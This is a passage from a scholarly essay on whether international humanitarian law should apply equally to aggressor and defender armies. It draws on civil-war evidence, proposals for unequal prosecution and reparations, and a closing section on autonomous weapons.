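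Military advantage can work for or against restraint. Sparing prisoners may lead more enemy soldiers to surrender, which benefits the captor even if the enemy takes no prisoners. In Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, military advantage worked against restraint. Both states had joined the 1925 treaty against chemical weapons, but Iraq used mustard gas to stop Iranian advances that it was struggling to hold back. Iran retaliated later on a much smaller scale. Iraq evidently thought the benefit of using gas outweighed the risk of any response, so neither the treaty nor reciprocity deterred it.

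How much reputation restrains a state depends on who is watching and what they can do. An aggressor that needs foreign weapons may behave better than its victims could force it to, while a state with its own arms industry and a veto in the Security Council has less to lose. The surveys suggest that foreign publics notice compliance, but that few people want to send troops because of it.

All three explanations fit some of the behaviour that Morrow attributes to reciprocity, but they imply different effects of unequal law. If A spares prisoners only because B does, giving B permission to kill prisoners would quickly end A's restraint. If A spares them to keep its own troops in order, the permission might change little. If A spares them to protect its reputation, the permission would have mixed effects, because outsiders might sympathise with A when B killed prisoners, or might think that A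 deserved it as the aggressor.

### Why these studies do not test unequal law

Morrow's data cover only wars fought under rules that were formally the same for aggressor and victim. They can show whether one army's conduct follows the other's under those rules, but not what would have happened if the law had given the victim extra rights.

The closest existing case to a law that favors one side is a war in which only one side has ratified a treaty. Morrow compares such wars with wars in which both sides have ratified. But a state that refuses to ratify reveals something about its plans to its enemies, as Japan did when it stayed out of the 1929 convention on prisoners. Giving extra rights to a victim of aggression would not reveal anything about the victim's plans. The comparison is also becoming less useful because, as Chilton points out, 196 countries have signed the Geneva Conventions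 of 1949, so membership now reveals little about what any of them will do.

The model itself doesn't require perfect equality. Suppose the law lets B break the rule in a random fraction *f* of battles, while A must always keep it. A's average payoff from complying falls from 3 to 3(1 − *f*), and the threat of permanent retaliation now restrains A only if

δ ≥ 2/(4 − 3*f*).

On these figures, if B uses its permission in one battle out of ten, the required δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.54. If B uses it in one battle out of two, the required δ is 0.8. Once *f* reaches two thirds, no threat can keep A to the bargain, because complying is no better for A than unrestricted killing.

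However, the calculation generously assumes that A will recognise each use of the permission as part of the agreed rules. An army that denies being the aggressor will regard it as a violation and retaliate. The two sides would then lack Morrow's common conjecture even if *f* were tiny. How often that would happen depends on how governments actually react. Civil wars are better evidence of this than wars between states, because the law already gives the two sides in a civil war different rights.

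## What happens where the law already treats the two sides unequally?

The two bridges could instead be in a civil war. Rebels in the north of B blow up a bridge that carries the government's ammunition, and a government pilot bombs a bridge that carries theirs. Each attack kills 12 fighters and 4 civilians. IHL applies the same test to both attacks. But the pilot has committed no crime under B's law, while the government can try the rebel who laid the charge for 16 murders, even if he followed every rule of IHL.

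If critics of unequal law are right, this rebel has little reason to follow the rules. Most wars today are civil wars, so there is a good deal of evidence about what such rebels do.

### The same rules without the immunity

The laws of war that govern armed conflicts within a state bind both sides. Common Article 3, so called because it is identical in all four Geneva Conventions, requires each party to treat humanely anyone who is out of the fight. Additional Protocol II of 1977 adds more detailed rules, but only for civil wars in which the rebels control territory. Most of the rules on choosing targets come from custom.

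The laws of war don't give rebels in a civil war combatant privilege. The government's soldiers don't need it, because national law already authorises them to fight. The law professors Marco Sassòli and Shany debated this arrangement in *Should the obligations of states and armed groups under international humanitarian law* (2011). Sassòli points out that every state forbids anyone except its own organs to wage war, and that IHL doesn't require a state to treat rebels and soldiers equally in its own courts.

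States have been careful to preserve this inequality. Common Article 3 ends by stating that applying it doesn't change the legal status of the parties, so a government can obey it without recognising the rebels. States also left a power to detain enemy fighters out of the treaties on civil war. *Equality of belligerents between States and armed groups* (Jacques, 2025) quotes a British appeal court's explanation that rebels could otherwise have claimed an equal right to detain government soldiers.

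International courts have added another inequality. An act is a war crime only if it has a sufficient link to the armed conflict. In the case of Ahmad al-Mahdi, who took part in destroying mausoleums in Timbuktu, the International Criminal Court found that link in the rebels' control of the city. Jacques objects that courts require a closer link when a state governs territory, so the same act may be a war crime for a rebel administration but not for a government. The looser requirement for rebels is meant to protect people whom human rights law may not cover, since on the traditional view it doesn't bind rebels.

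### Why obey if the punishment comes anyway?

Denying rebels immunity for fighting could weaken their restraint. Suppose a state's courts give 30 years to anyone who kills prisoners and 20 years to anyone who merely fights for the rebels. A government soldier who kills prisoners risks 30 years instead of none. A rebel who does the same risks 30 instead of 20, so only the extra 10 years deter him. If the state executes every rebel it catches, the law gives him no added penalty to fear for killing prisoners.

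This overstates the difference where governments rarely prosecute their own men, since a soldier who expects no trial has nothing to fear either. But the rebel also lacks a reward that soldiers receive in wars between states, where a soldier who wears a uniform becomes a prisoner of war when captured. A uniform only makes a rebel easier for the government to find.

Punishing people for fighting can also lead the other side to retaliate. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, the Union put captured Confederate privateers on trial as pirates. The Confederacy chose captured Union officers by lot and threatened to hang them if the privateers were hanged. The Union then treated the privateers as prisoners of war. It still regarded the Confederates as rebels, but it could not punish them as rebels without endangering its captured officers.

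### Amnesty at the end of the war

Under Article 6(5) of Protocol II, the authorities in power are to "endeavour to grant the broadest possible amnesty" when the fighting ends. Colombia's 2016 amnesty law for the FARC guerrillas, for example, covered rebellion and deaths in combat that were compatible with IHL, but excluded war crimes. A guerrilla who had killed soldiers without violating IHL therefore received, years later, roughly the immunity from prosecution that combatant privilege would have given him at the time.

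An amnesty restores the incentive to obey the rules only to the extent that fighters expect to receive it. If a rebel thinks he has an even chance of an amnesty for ordinary fighting, his expected sentence if he keeps the rules falls from 20 years to 10, and killing prisoners would add 20 years. If he is sure of the amnesty, killing prisoners would add the full 30 years, as it would for a soldier. But under Article 6(5), governments need only try to grant an amnesty, and a government that promises leniency too early may make rebellion more attractive. An amnesty that also covered atrocities would remove the incentive again.

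### Rebels with an approved cause

Protocol I treats a war as an international conflict when a people exercising its right to self-determination fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. A liberation movement that formally undertakes to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol acquires the same rights and duties under them as a state, and its fighters can have combatant privilege.

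This is the closest the modern treaties have come to letting a side's cause affect its soldiers' rights. But an approved cause only gives the rebels equal standing with the government. An early draft went further and would have required government troops to distinguish themselves from civilians at all times, but members of resistance movements only during military operations. Jacques recounts that Norway and others objected to unequal duties, and the final article gave both sides the same limited exception.

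The provision has had little effect in practice. Jacques knows of only one movement that has gained this status, the Polisario Front, which is fighting Morocco for the independence of Western Sahara. Switzerland, which administers the treaties, accepted the Front's declaration in 2015. A government that applied the provision to its own rebels would have to concede that it was a colonial, occupying or racist power, and states that expected the accusation had good reason to stay out of the Protocol. When President Reagan refused to seek American ratification in 1987, he gave the special status of liberation wars as one of his reasons. Even this mild use of a side's cause was hindered because the accused side doesn't accept the description.

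### Fighters without the privilege in wars between states

Some people who fight in international wars also lack immunity. These "unprivileged belligerents", as lawyers call them, include civilians who take up arms and fighters who lose prisoner-of-war status by disguising themselves.

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that no captured Taliban fighter was a prisoner of war. His administration argued that the Taliban had not distinguished themselves from civilians or followed the laws of war. It made this decision without the individual hearings that the Third Geneva Convention requires in cases of doubt. It also held that the Conventions didn't protect members of al-Qaeda, not even through common Article 3. The Supreme Court rejected the claim about common Article 3 in Hamdan v. Rumsfeld in 2006.

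Prisoner-of-war status is supposed to give soldiers a reason to wear uniforms, and deciding it for a whole force at once weakens that reason. If B refuses the status to all of A's soldiers because many of them fight in disguise, the ones who wear uniforms gain nothing by it.

The United States also blurred the difference between fighting without immunity and committing a war crime. On the usual view, an unprivileged fighter who kills a soldier in battle may be guilty of murder under national law, but his lack of privilege doesn't by itself make the killing a violation of IHL. In 2010 Omar Khadr, whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan when he was 15, pleaded guilty before a military commission to murder in violation of the law of war for throwing a grenade that killed an American soldier. If killing a soldier is a war crime for such a fighter, the law gives him less reason to aim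 only at soldiers.

### How rebels actually behave

The strongest version of the prediction is that rebels will hardly ever show restraint, because the law will punish them whatever they do. In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016), the political scientist Jessica Stanton recorded which sides used four severe forms of violence against civilians in all civil wars from 1989 to 2010. Her data cover 103 rebel groups and the governments they fought.

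| Violence against civilians | Rebel groups | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Massacres | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Burning homes or crops | 27.2% | 47.1% |
| Bombing or shelling civilian targets | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Forced expulsion | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| None of the four | 41.8% | 49% |

About 43 of the 103 rebel groups used none of these methods, so the strongest version of the prediction is false. Stanton claims only that these groups largely respected civilian immunity, not that they never attacked a civilian. Governments held back somewhat more often overall, but the difference would have disappeared if seven or eight more rebel groups had done the same.

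Stanton thinks restraint is usually deliberate and depends on whose support a side needs. A rebel movement that wants to appeal to a whole country has more to lose by killing civilians than one that speaks for a single ethnic group. Rebels fighting a dictatorship also tend to need foreign help, because bombing the public is unlikely to make a dictator negotiate.

Her opening cases fit this account. UN investigators in Darfur found no systematic attacks on civilians by the two main rebel groups fighting Omar al-Bashir's regime. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia, which began its revolt under the Suharto dictatorship, killed suspected informers but did not punish whole villages. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), by contrast, fought an elected government in Turkey. Its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, announced in June 1993 that it would attack tourist targets. Less than three weeks later, bombs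 in the resort of Antalya wounded 26 people.

Hyeran Jo, in *Compliant Rebels* (2015), also attributes rebels' restraint to the support they hope to win. She studied the killing of civilians, the use of child soldiers and whether groups let outsiders visit their detention centres, and argues that rebels comply when they want legitimacy from people who care about human rights. She contrasts the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front in El Salvador, which signed a human rights agreement with the government in 1990, with the Lord's Resistance Army, one of whose commanders told a recruit to begin by killing his family.

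Fazal (2017), in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*, argues that secessionists are especially likely to comply with the laws of war, because compliance shows that they could be responsible members of the international community they want to join. Unequal law might even strengthen that signal. A movement that spares prisoners even though its own fighters face prison if captured gives better evidence of its intentions than one that spares them in exchange for immunity. But the signal works only if foreign governments are watching and might reward it.

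Governments, however, may try to avoid the law's obligations. According to a summary by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Fazal's later book *Wars of Law* argues that states have largely stopped declaring war partly to avoid committing themselves unambiguously to IHL. Jacques notes that in civil wars, states often deny that an armed conflict exists. So immunity doesn't ensure that a side will accept the rules.

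These studies show that other rewards can partly replace immunity, but not that immunity makes no difference. None of the rebel groups had legal immunity, so its absence can't explain why some behaved better than others, and nobody can tell from Stanton's figures whether 60 of the groups, rather than 43, would have held back if they had had it. Also, leaders mostly decide whether to use the four forms of violence, whereas the sentencing example concerns an ordinary fighter holding a prisoner. A better test would compare how rebels treated prisoners before and after they had reason to expect an amnesty.

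### Promises that rebels make for themselves

Rebel groups can't normally join treaties, so Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, invites them to sign "deeds of commitment" and accept monitoring. The first deed bans anti-personnel mines, and others cover matters such as child soldiers.

Several dozen groups have signed the mine deed. One of them, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, signed in 2001, two years before Sudan ratified the treaty that bans the same weapons. The movement accepted a duty that didn't yet fully bind its enemy, which is hard to explain by reciprocity alone.

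But the groups that sign may be those that found mines least useful or most wanted foreign approval, just as states that ratify a treaty may already intend to keep it. Sassòli credits Geneva Call with obtaining and monitoring promises on well-defined issues. He thinks it is much harder to persuade certain groups to give up suicide attacks on civilians, hostage-taking or human shields when they usually fight that way. The deeds may therefore do the most good among groups that give up little by obeying them.

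### Are equal duties realistic?

Sassòli argues that the law treats the two sides unequally in a more practical sense. States write the rules and check that their own armies can follow them, but nobody does this for rebels. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, for example, detention must have a basis in previously established law. A rebel group without a legislature can comply by detaining nobody, but Sassòli fears that it will then shoot enemies who surrender because it has nowhere to put them.

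He proposes a sliding scale in which the government would have to obey all of IHL, while a rebel group's duties would grow with its organisation and control of territory. In the Spanish Civil War, both sides governed territory and fought mainly with regular armies, so they could have followed nearly all the rules for wars between states, whereas a group hiding in government territory could not. To stop weak groups from claiming that they can win only by killing civilians, the law would set duties for categories of groups and keep a humanitarian minimum for everyone.

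Yuval Shany, who later helped draft the UN Human Rights Committee's comment on the right to life, replied that this would reward weakness. If building a prison camp brings new legal duties, a group has a reason not to build one. The sliding scale partly avoids this problem because it doesn't measure each group's ability separately, and because groups want territory for reasons that matter far more to them than the law. The objection is stronger for prisons and accurate weapons, which a group can do without.

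The two also disagree about how soldiers and governments would react to unequal duties. Sassòli thinks that soldiers who know their enemy has fewer duties will be less inclined to answer its violations with their own. He says that no soldier in Afghanistan expected the Taliban to follow the rules that his own commander enforced. Shany thinks that even a fictional equality helps governments accept the law, and that without it they might deny that IHL applies. Neither offers data. Both effects could be real, since a soldier may not expect the Taliban to follow the rules while his parliament still refuses to ratify a treaty that openly excuses them.

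Shany would make allowances within the existing rules. IHL already requires "feasible" precautions, and a rich army with drones may be able to take precautions that a militia can't. Human rights law could place extra duties on the state, and outsiders could put more effort into enforcing the law against governments. This approach would help with precautions but not with the detention problem, because a rule that requires a prior law either applies to the armed group or doesn't.

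The journal that published the exchange asked the two men to take opposite positions and warned readers that their real views were more nuanced. Sassòli had written elsewhere that without equality, IHL would be even less likely to be respected in civil wars. He also thinks the stakes of the debate are limited, because most suffering in these wars comes from rape, torture and the killing of helpless people, which any group can refrain from.

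### The 2025 proposal to redefine equality

Part of the disagreement arises because the equal application principle doesn't fit civil wars neatly. It requires states to ignore who broke the rules on going to war, but international law has no rule against starting a civil war. Jacques therefore separates two ideas. "Symmetry of application" means that a party can't refuse to apply IHL because of the enemy's cause or, in a civil war, because the enemy broke national law by rebelling. "Symmetry of substance" means that the rules have the same content for both sides. Sovereign equality normally ensures this between states, but rebels aren't sovereign, so Jacques argues that the principle of equality has to ensure it directly.

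On his account, a side may volunteer for extra duties, as Geneva Call's signatories do, but it can't give itself extra rights. Rules written for states would also need adjusting before they apply in a civil war, so that both sides can follow them. Such adjustments would meet some of Sassòli's concern without a separate scale of duties for rebels, though they could lower the standard for the government too.

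Jacques bases the proposal on the claim that no party would willingly obey stricter rules than its opponent. The studies of rebel groups make this doubtful as a general claim, because groups often restrain themselves even when their enemy doesn't. In Darfur, for instance, the Bashir regime massacred civilians, while the main rebel groups mostly attacked military targets and the police.

The legal scholar Terry Gill has a different objection. He argues that the two sides in a civil war aren't meaningfully equal as long as an act that IHL allows remains a crime under national law. Jacques replies that equal rules don't require equal status, and he leaves the effect of national law outside his proposal. That is a reasonable way to define a principle of IHL, but the rebel at the bridge has to consider both bodies of law when deciding what to do.

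### Why an aggressor's army may react differently

In civil wars, the inequality depends on legal status rather than on which side is just. A rebel who resists genocide lacks the combatant's privilege, while a soldier who fights him on the regime's lawful orders doesn't need it. Because the law doesn't depend on who is right, both sides usually know whom it favours. If the law favoured the just side, both sides would claim the extra rights, which is the main danger McMahan sees in such a law.

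Civil wars also provide evidence about only one kind of unequal law. The government can punish rebels for fighting, but under IHL it may not kill civilians or prisoners whom the rebels must spare. Stanton's figures are therefore relevant to a proposal to try A's ordinary soldiers for joining the invasion, but we can learn almost nothing from them about a proposal to let B's forces kill the newspaper owner.

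Even for trials, how rebels behave is an imperfect guide to how states would. Many rebels depend on local people for food and shelter and on foreigners for recognition, so they have reasons for restraint that a well-armed state may lack. They also rarely hold enough prisoners, or control enough territory, to answer each trial with one of their own. The Confederacy was an exception, and its threat to retaliate worked within months. If B began to try A's pilots for murder, A could probably respond by trying B's pilots.

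## Could the law be made partly unequal without losing restraint?

Besides trying A's pilots for murder, the law could favour B by giving B's forces extra permissions, putting heavier duties on one of the armies, prosecuting A's war criminals first or making A pay for the war afterwards. These changes would not all affect a soldier from A in the same way, and their effect on restraint depends on whether he still has as good a reason to spare prisoners and civilians during the fighting.

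### Taking a permission from one side without adding to the other's

In *The Liability of Ordinary Soldiers for Crimes of Aggression*, Rodin (2007) thinks the case for unequal rules is "only half right". He separates two changes that are often confused. *Permissive asymmetry* would give just combatants more freedom than they have now, such as a right to cause more civilian deaths for a good cause. *Restrictive asymmetry* would take away unjust combatants' permission to kill. Rodin accepts only the restriction. Under his rules, neither crew may aim at civilians, and only B's crew may bomb the bridge.

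To defend this, he imagines people choosing the rules of war without knowing which side they will be on or whether they will be soldiers or civilians. They do know how wars start and how soldiers think. They want to be safe and to respect other people's rights. They can work out that most combatants fight for an unjust side, because some wars are unjust on both sides. They also expect, as McMahan does, that most of these combatants think they are in the right.

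Suppose the law let a just side kill up to 10 civilians to destroy a bridge, but an unjust side only 4. A's crew is on the unjust side but believes in its war, so it also goes up to 10. Both armies now kill more civilians, and neither gains an advantage. The people choosing the rules would therefore face a greater risk of being killed and of wrongly killing others while sincerely believing they had the right. In the break-even model of McMahan's argument, this example sets *q*, the share of unjust sides that claim the permission, close to 1 and *g*, the good the permission does, close to zero. That value of *g* is questionable, because an extra permission to bomb would help B if B had most of the aircraft.

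The restriction can't escalate a war in this way. If A's soldiers wrongly believe they are on the just side, they will fight as they do now, with no new licence to do harm. But a defender's soldiers might doubt their cause and refuse to fight. Rodin replies that there is no strong evidence that individual responsibility makes armies less effective. He adds that the ban on offensive war is clear enough for such doubts to weaken aggressors more than defenders.

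If the law already treats A's soldiers as criminals for fighting, they might still see little point in sparing civilians. Rodin proposes treating violations of the present rules as aggravating circumstances, so that killing soldiers in an unjust war is a crime and killing civilians is a worse one. How well this works depends on the length of the prison sentences. The rebel who faced 20 years for fighting risked only 10 more for killing prisoners, but if fighting alone carried two years, he would risk 28 more. A mild penalty would preserve most of the incentive to obey the rules. It would do less to address McMahan's worry about surrender, because even two years in prison gives a soldier some reason to fight on.

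Rodin also rejects trials by the victors. A thief is still guilty if every court in his country is corrupt, but those courts have no authority to punish him. Likewise, only an impartial court could try A's crew, and Rodin suggests that the International Criminal Court (ICC) or a successor might one day have that power. The ICC can now try only leaders for aggression. Until that changes, ordinary soldiers would have only a "latent" liability. The proposal would therefore change little for now, which is largely why it is safe. Soldiers with no trial to fear would have no new reason to avoid surrender.

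### Heavier duties for the stronger army

Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, asks whether the United States should have to meet stricter standards than the Taliban. She sets aside the justice of each side's cause and considers linking duties to capability, as trade and climate treaties do when they require more of rich states. A stronger army might have to buy more precise weapons, accept greater risks to its own soldiers or send food and medicine to enemy civilians. This wouldn't require separate rules, because courts could apply the existing duty of precaution more strictly to a rich army, much as Shany suggests for civil wars.

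Giving the stronger side heavier duties avoids the dispute over who started the war, and it is often obvious which side is stronger. But the stronger side may be the one in the right. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 was far stronger than Iraq, so the heavier duties would have fallen on the states repelling an aggressor.

Blum doubts that heavier duties for the stronger army would reliably protect more people. A state that breaks a climate treaty usually wants to save money, and the harm to others is a side effect. An army at war wants to harm its enemy, so a rule that makes it lose more soldiers also makes it less likely to win. That gives the stronger army a reason to break the rule. But it will sometimes have its own reasons to show restraint. The American counterinsurgency manual warned that killing five insurgents does more harm than good if the resulting civilian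 deaths lead 50 people to join the insurgency.

The weaker side could also exploit the rule. Suppose the law banned air strikes against an enemy that has no air defences. That enemy might stop hiding among civilians because it had less to fear. Or it might hide among them more often, because it could now ambush the infantry sent in place of aircraft. It might even start a war it would otherwise have avoided, although the stronger state might become more reluctant to start one.

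Some duties are easier to abuse than others. Blum thinks that requiring rich armies to buy precise weapons or deliver aid could well help civilians, but that requiring them to risk more soldiers gives the enemy more to gain from using human shields. She also considers requiring both armies to keep the ordinary rules, but giving the stronger one extra duties only if the weaker one complies. This gives the weaker side a reason for restraint, unless its leaders think pictures of their own dead civilians help their cause.

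Lowering the standard for weaker armies might also save lives. In Blum's example, a weak force kills six civilians for every enemy soldier because it has given up on obeying the law. If it made the effort to meet a limit of four, 200 fewer civilians would die for every 100 soldiers killed. But a more careful force that now kills two civilians for every soldier might relax to four, and then 200 more civilians would die for every 100 soldiers killed.

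### Equal rules but unequal prosecution

In *Unequal Enforcement of the Law*, Combs (2019) proposes keeping the rules equal but changing whom international prosecutors choose to try. International courts can try only a tiny fraction of war criminals, and Combs wants them to count fighting for the aggressor as one factor in favour of prosecution. A's airmen would still face no trial for a lawful attack. But an officer from A who had prisoners shot would be more likely to face trial than an officer from B who did the same.

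Suppose each side has 1,000 war criminals and a court can try 20 people. If it tries 10 from each side, every war criminal has a 1 per cent chance of being tried. If it tries 15 from A and 5 from B, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent for A's war criminals and falls to 0.5 per cent for B's. A's soldiers then have slightly more reason to keep the rules, because they can avoid the extra risk by obeying them. Rodin's penalty for fighting lacks this advantage, because a soldier from A can't escape it by sparing prisoners.

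The danger is that B's soldiers will become less careful. Combs agrees that a court known in advance to try only aggressors would in effect exempt defenders from the rules. She expects a partial priority to do little damage, because punishment is already rare and soldiers can't estimate their risk precisely. She compares such a priority to drug prosecutions in the United States, which fall disproportionately on African Americans. She sees no reason to think this disparity leads white Americans to break the drug laws more often, but she gives no data.

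That comparison also suggests an objection, that courts should enforce an equal law equally. Combs replies that lawmakers usually make a law equal because they think the differences between people don't matter to its purpose, whereas the laws of war are equal only because unequal ones would work badly. Walzer would reject this reply because he thinks the two crews have the same moral rights.

Prosecutors would also have to identify the aggressor. Combs would have them ignore the factor in unclear cases, and she points out that most trials take place long after the fighting, when more evidence is available. She would apply the priority to civil wars too, where prosecutors would have to judge which side was morally rather than legally at fault for starting the war.

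Her main example is the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which dealt with the country's civil war of 1991–2002. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) began the war, and a truth commission attributed about 60 per cent of the abuses to it. To avoid appearing biased, the prosecutor indicted three leaders each from the RUF, another armed group and the Civil Defence Forces, which had formed to resist the rebels. Many Sierra Leoneans accepted that the Civil Defence Forces had committed crimes but opposed the trials of its leaders. The court feared that detaining one of them, Sam Hinga Norman, might lead his former fighters to take up arms. One judge, Bankole Thompson, thought the Civil Defence Forces defendants should go free because they had fought to restore an elected government.

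Combs doesn't go as far as Thompson, but she takes the public anger as evidence that giving priority to prosecuting aggressors would match people's moral intuitions and make courts more legitimate. But that intuition may be dangerous to encourage, because it resembles the view of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey who would have let a massacre go unpunished if the soldiers' cause was just. The court could also have tried more RUF leaders because the RUF committed more of the crimes, without considering who started the war.

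Combs thinks philosophers who reject moral equality should welcome her proposal, because it distinguishes between just and unjust combatants. But it does so only for those who commit war crimes. The proposal would change nothing for A's crew, and revisionists object to that crew's killing of the 12 soldiers. Combs would reply that trying soldiers merely for fighting is unrealistic when most atrocities against civilians go unpunished.

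### Making the aggressor pay

A state that breaks international law must compensate for the damage it causes. Since A's invasion was illegal, A could owe B for the bridge and the 16 deaths even though its crew complied with IHL. The crew would keep its immunity, because the state would owe the compensation.

The UN Security Council applied this reasoning to Iraq in 1991. It declared Iraq liable for any direct loss resulting from its unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait, and created the United Nations Compensation Commission to handle the claims. Individuals, companies and governments filed about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. The commission awarded $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of the amount claimed. Iraq paid the awards out of its oil revenue and finished in January 2022.

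Claimants didn't have to show that Iraqi soldiers had broken the laws of war. Iraq had to pay for damage from either side's military operations, so if a coalition bomb destroyed a Kuwaiti warehouse, Iraq could owe the owner. But the commission did not charge Iraq for the coalition's military costs. Coalition soldiers generally couldn't claim for injuries from the fighting, though they could claim if Iraq had mistreated them as prisoners in violation of IHL.

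Eritrea and Ethiopia, which fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, agreed to set up a claims commission that could hear both sides. In 2005 the commission found that Eritrea had broken the UN Charter by attacking the town of Badme in May 1998. A separate boundary commission had already placed Badme in Eritrea, but the claims commission held that a state may not use force to take disputed land that its neighbour peacefully administers. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million, partly for the illegal attack and partly for violations of the laws of war. Eritrea kept its own claims under the laws of war even though it was the aggressor, and the commission awarded it about $163.5 million for Ethiopia's violations.

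The commissioners refused to make Eritrea pay for every loss in the war. They limited its liability for the attack to damage it could reasonably have foreseen, and they took account of both countries' poverty. They also warned that making a state pay heavily for conduct that the laws of war allow could weaken those laws and the incentive to obey them.

Suppose A must pay $1 million for every civilian it kills unlawfully, but nothing for lawful killings. The 4 deaths at the bridge cost it nothing, while deliberately shooting 4 civilians costs it $4 million. If A must instead pay $1 million for every civilian death in its illegal war, both acts cost $4 million, so A pays no extra penalty for breaking the rules. It would still save money by killing fewer civilians, even when killing them would be lawful. But once A owes more than it can ever pay, another death adds nothing to what it will actually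 pay. An extra charge for violations would preserve the incentive to follow the rules only if A could afford the total.

These incentives affect governments more than soldiers, because the treasury pays. They could still influence how carefully a government trains and disciplines its troops. But neither commission existed until the fighting was over, so we can't learn from their records whether such a debt changes how an army fights. A government that expects a huge bill might also keep fighting rather than accept a peace that includes it.

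The cost also falls on people who had no part in the aggression. Iraqis born after the invasion of Kuwait were still paying for it as adults. This should trouble revisionists, who insist on individual responsibility. They could reply that without compensation the loss would fall on the victims, who are at least as innocent.

### Claims against Russia

Ukraine's claims are at a much earlier stage. Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026), a law firm article, describes a three-step process: a register of damage, a commission to decide claims and a fund to pay them. The register, which opened in April 2024, only records claims. It had received about 200,000 by November 2026, according to Anderson's *In the digital realm of the “RD4U* (2026).

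States signed a treaty to create the commission in December 2025. The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to begin work. By mid-September 2026, 40 countries had signed the treaty, but only nine states and the European Union had ratified it, according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026). There was still no fund in May 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *The International Claims Commission For Ukraine (ICCU)* (2026) put the cost of reconstruction and recovery at nearly $600 billion. In September, Naiduk's *War compensations for Ukrainians* (2026) reported that Ukrainians affected by the war had not yet received any compensation.

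Crowell & Moring explain that claims under this system must concern damage in Ukraine since 24 February 2022 that resulted from Russia's internationally wrongful acts. The invasion is itself such an act, so a family who lost their flat in a lawful strike on a nearby barracks should be able to claim. But a Russian family whose home was hit by an unlawful Ukrainian strike across the border could not. The Eritrean commission, by contrast, heard claims from both sides.

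Because the register opened during the war, Russia's government has known for years that Ukraine is recording the damage. That gives it a financial reason for restraint only if it expects to pay more for each additional building it destroys, rather than nothing or a fixed sum.

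## Does the practical case for equal law hold when the combatants are machines?

The practical case for equal law rests largely on predictions about people. Soldiers believe their own governments, surrender more readily if they expect decent treatment, and sometimes take revenge when frightened or grieving. Suppose A sends an autonomous drone to the bridge instead of a crew. The drone kills the same 12 soldiers and 4 civilians, but it has no beliefs about the invasion, and B's courts can't deter it.

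Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. They rely on sensors and a preset target description, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely flown drone isn't autonomous if a person selects its targets and decides to attack them. Legally, the drone is a weapon, not a combatant, so questions about combatant privilege concern only the people who use it.

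### What changes when the cockpit is empty

When a machine carries out an attack, fear, exhaustion and grief no longer affect it. The political theorist Heather Roff reports in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them not to take revenge on civilians. Opponents answer that the weapons will struggle to tell fighters from civilians, particularly in counterinsurgency, and that proportionality depends too much on context for software to judge. Roff wrote in 2015, so the claim about software needs newer evidence.

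Removing the crew also changes how much a mistake can lose. In the earlier white-flag example, a soldier lost 1 point by shooting and 10 by trusting a false surrender, so he fired once he put the chance of a trick above 10 per cent. If A's army counts the loss of a drone as only half a point, and shooting still loses 1, holding fire is the better choice even when the surrender is certainly false. But the soldier's 1 point came mainly from guilt, which a drone doesn't feel, so its designers must choose the figure. If they choose a hundredth of a point, the drone fires whenever the chance of a trick is above 2 per cent, and it will kill more men who honestly surrender than the soldier would have.

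Machines would only partly reduce the ignorance that is central to Shue's account. B's own drone could circle above A's bridge for an hour, compare faces with photographs and perhaps check them against captured conscription lists. Suppose, generously, that 95 per cent of the soldiers it picked out as liable really were. The chance that 12 men it had picked were all liable would be 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a random dozen from an army in which 80 per cent are liable. That is much better, but almost half of such strikes would still kill someone who isn't liable. Even this accuracy would be possible only if a file or a camera could reveal why a man enlisted and what he believed.

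McMahan's arguments about punishment don't apply to the drone, because it can't have an excuse, surrender or serve a sentence. The arguments still apply to the officers who plan its missions and the technicians who arm it, if B captures them.

Drones may greatly reduce the number of people who have a good excuse for fighting in an unjust war. If 40 officers with drones replace 4,000 conscripts, the officers probably know more about the war than the conscripts would have, and had more choice about joining. A law against taking part in aggression is easier to defend when it applies to people like these officers, provided that an impartial court enforces it. Trials by the victors would be as dangerous as before.

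### Fewer prisoners to protect

Machines also weaken one of the reasons A has to treat B's soldiers well. In the earlier prisoner game, A spared prisoners because B could retaliate against A's. Let *r* be the share of A's soldiers who remain after machines replace the rest, and suppose that A's losses from retaliation shrink in proportion. A still gets 3 in a battle where both sides spare prisoners and 5 where only A kills them. But its payoff when both sides kill prisoners rises from 1 to 5 − 4*r*. The threat of permanent retaliation then restrains A only if

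δ ≥ 1/(2*r*),

where δ is the weight A gives to the next battle. With no machines, the condition is δ ≥ 0.5, as before. If machines replace a fifth of A's soldiers, δ must be at least 0.625. Once they replace half, the threat no longer works, because mutual killing is no worse for A than mutual restraint.

A may still want B to show restraint in return for its own, because B can attack A's cities. But the record of wars between states suggests that reciprocity protects civilians less than it protects prisoners. A might also spare prisoners to encourage surrender or to keep its allies.

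The people whom the drone attacks still need protection. The ICRC writes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking IHL. It is worried about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. If the drone can't recognise a surrender, B's soldiers may have no way to give up, and IHL forbids both sides to fight on the basis that they will leave no survivors.

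### Who decides that the war is just?

A's government still judges its own cause, and no authority that both sides accept can overrule it. McMahan's case against extra permissions for the just side depends most on this premise. In the break-even model, the permission prevented 100 wrongful deaths per just side and caused 300 per unjust side that claimed it. An equal ban was therefore better if *q*, the share of unjust sides claiming the permission, was above one third.

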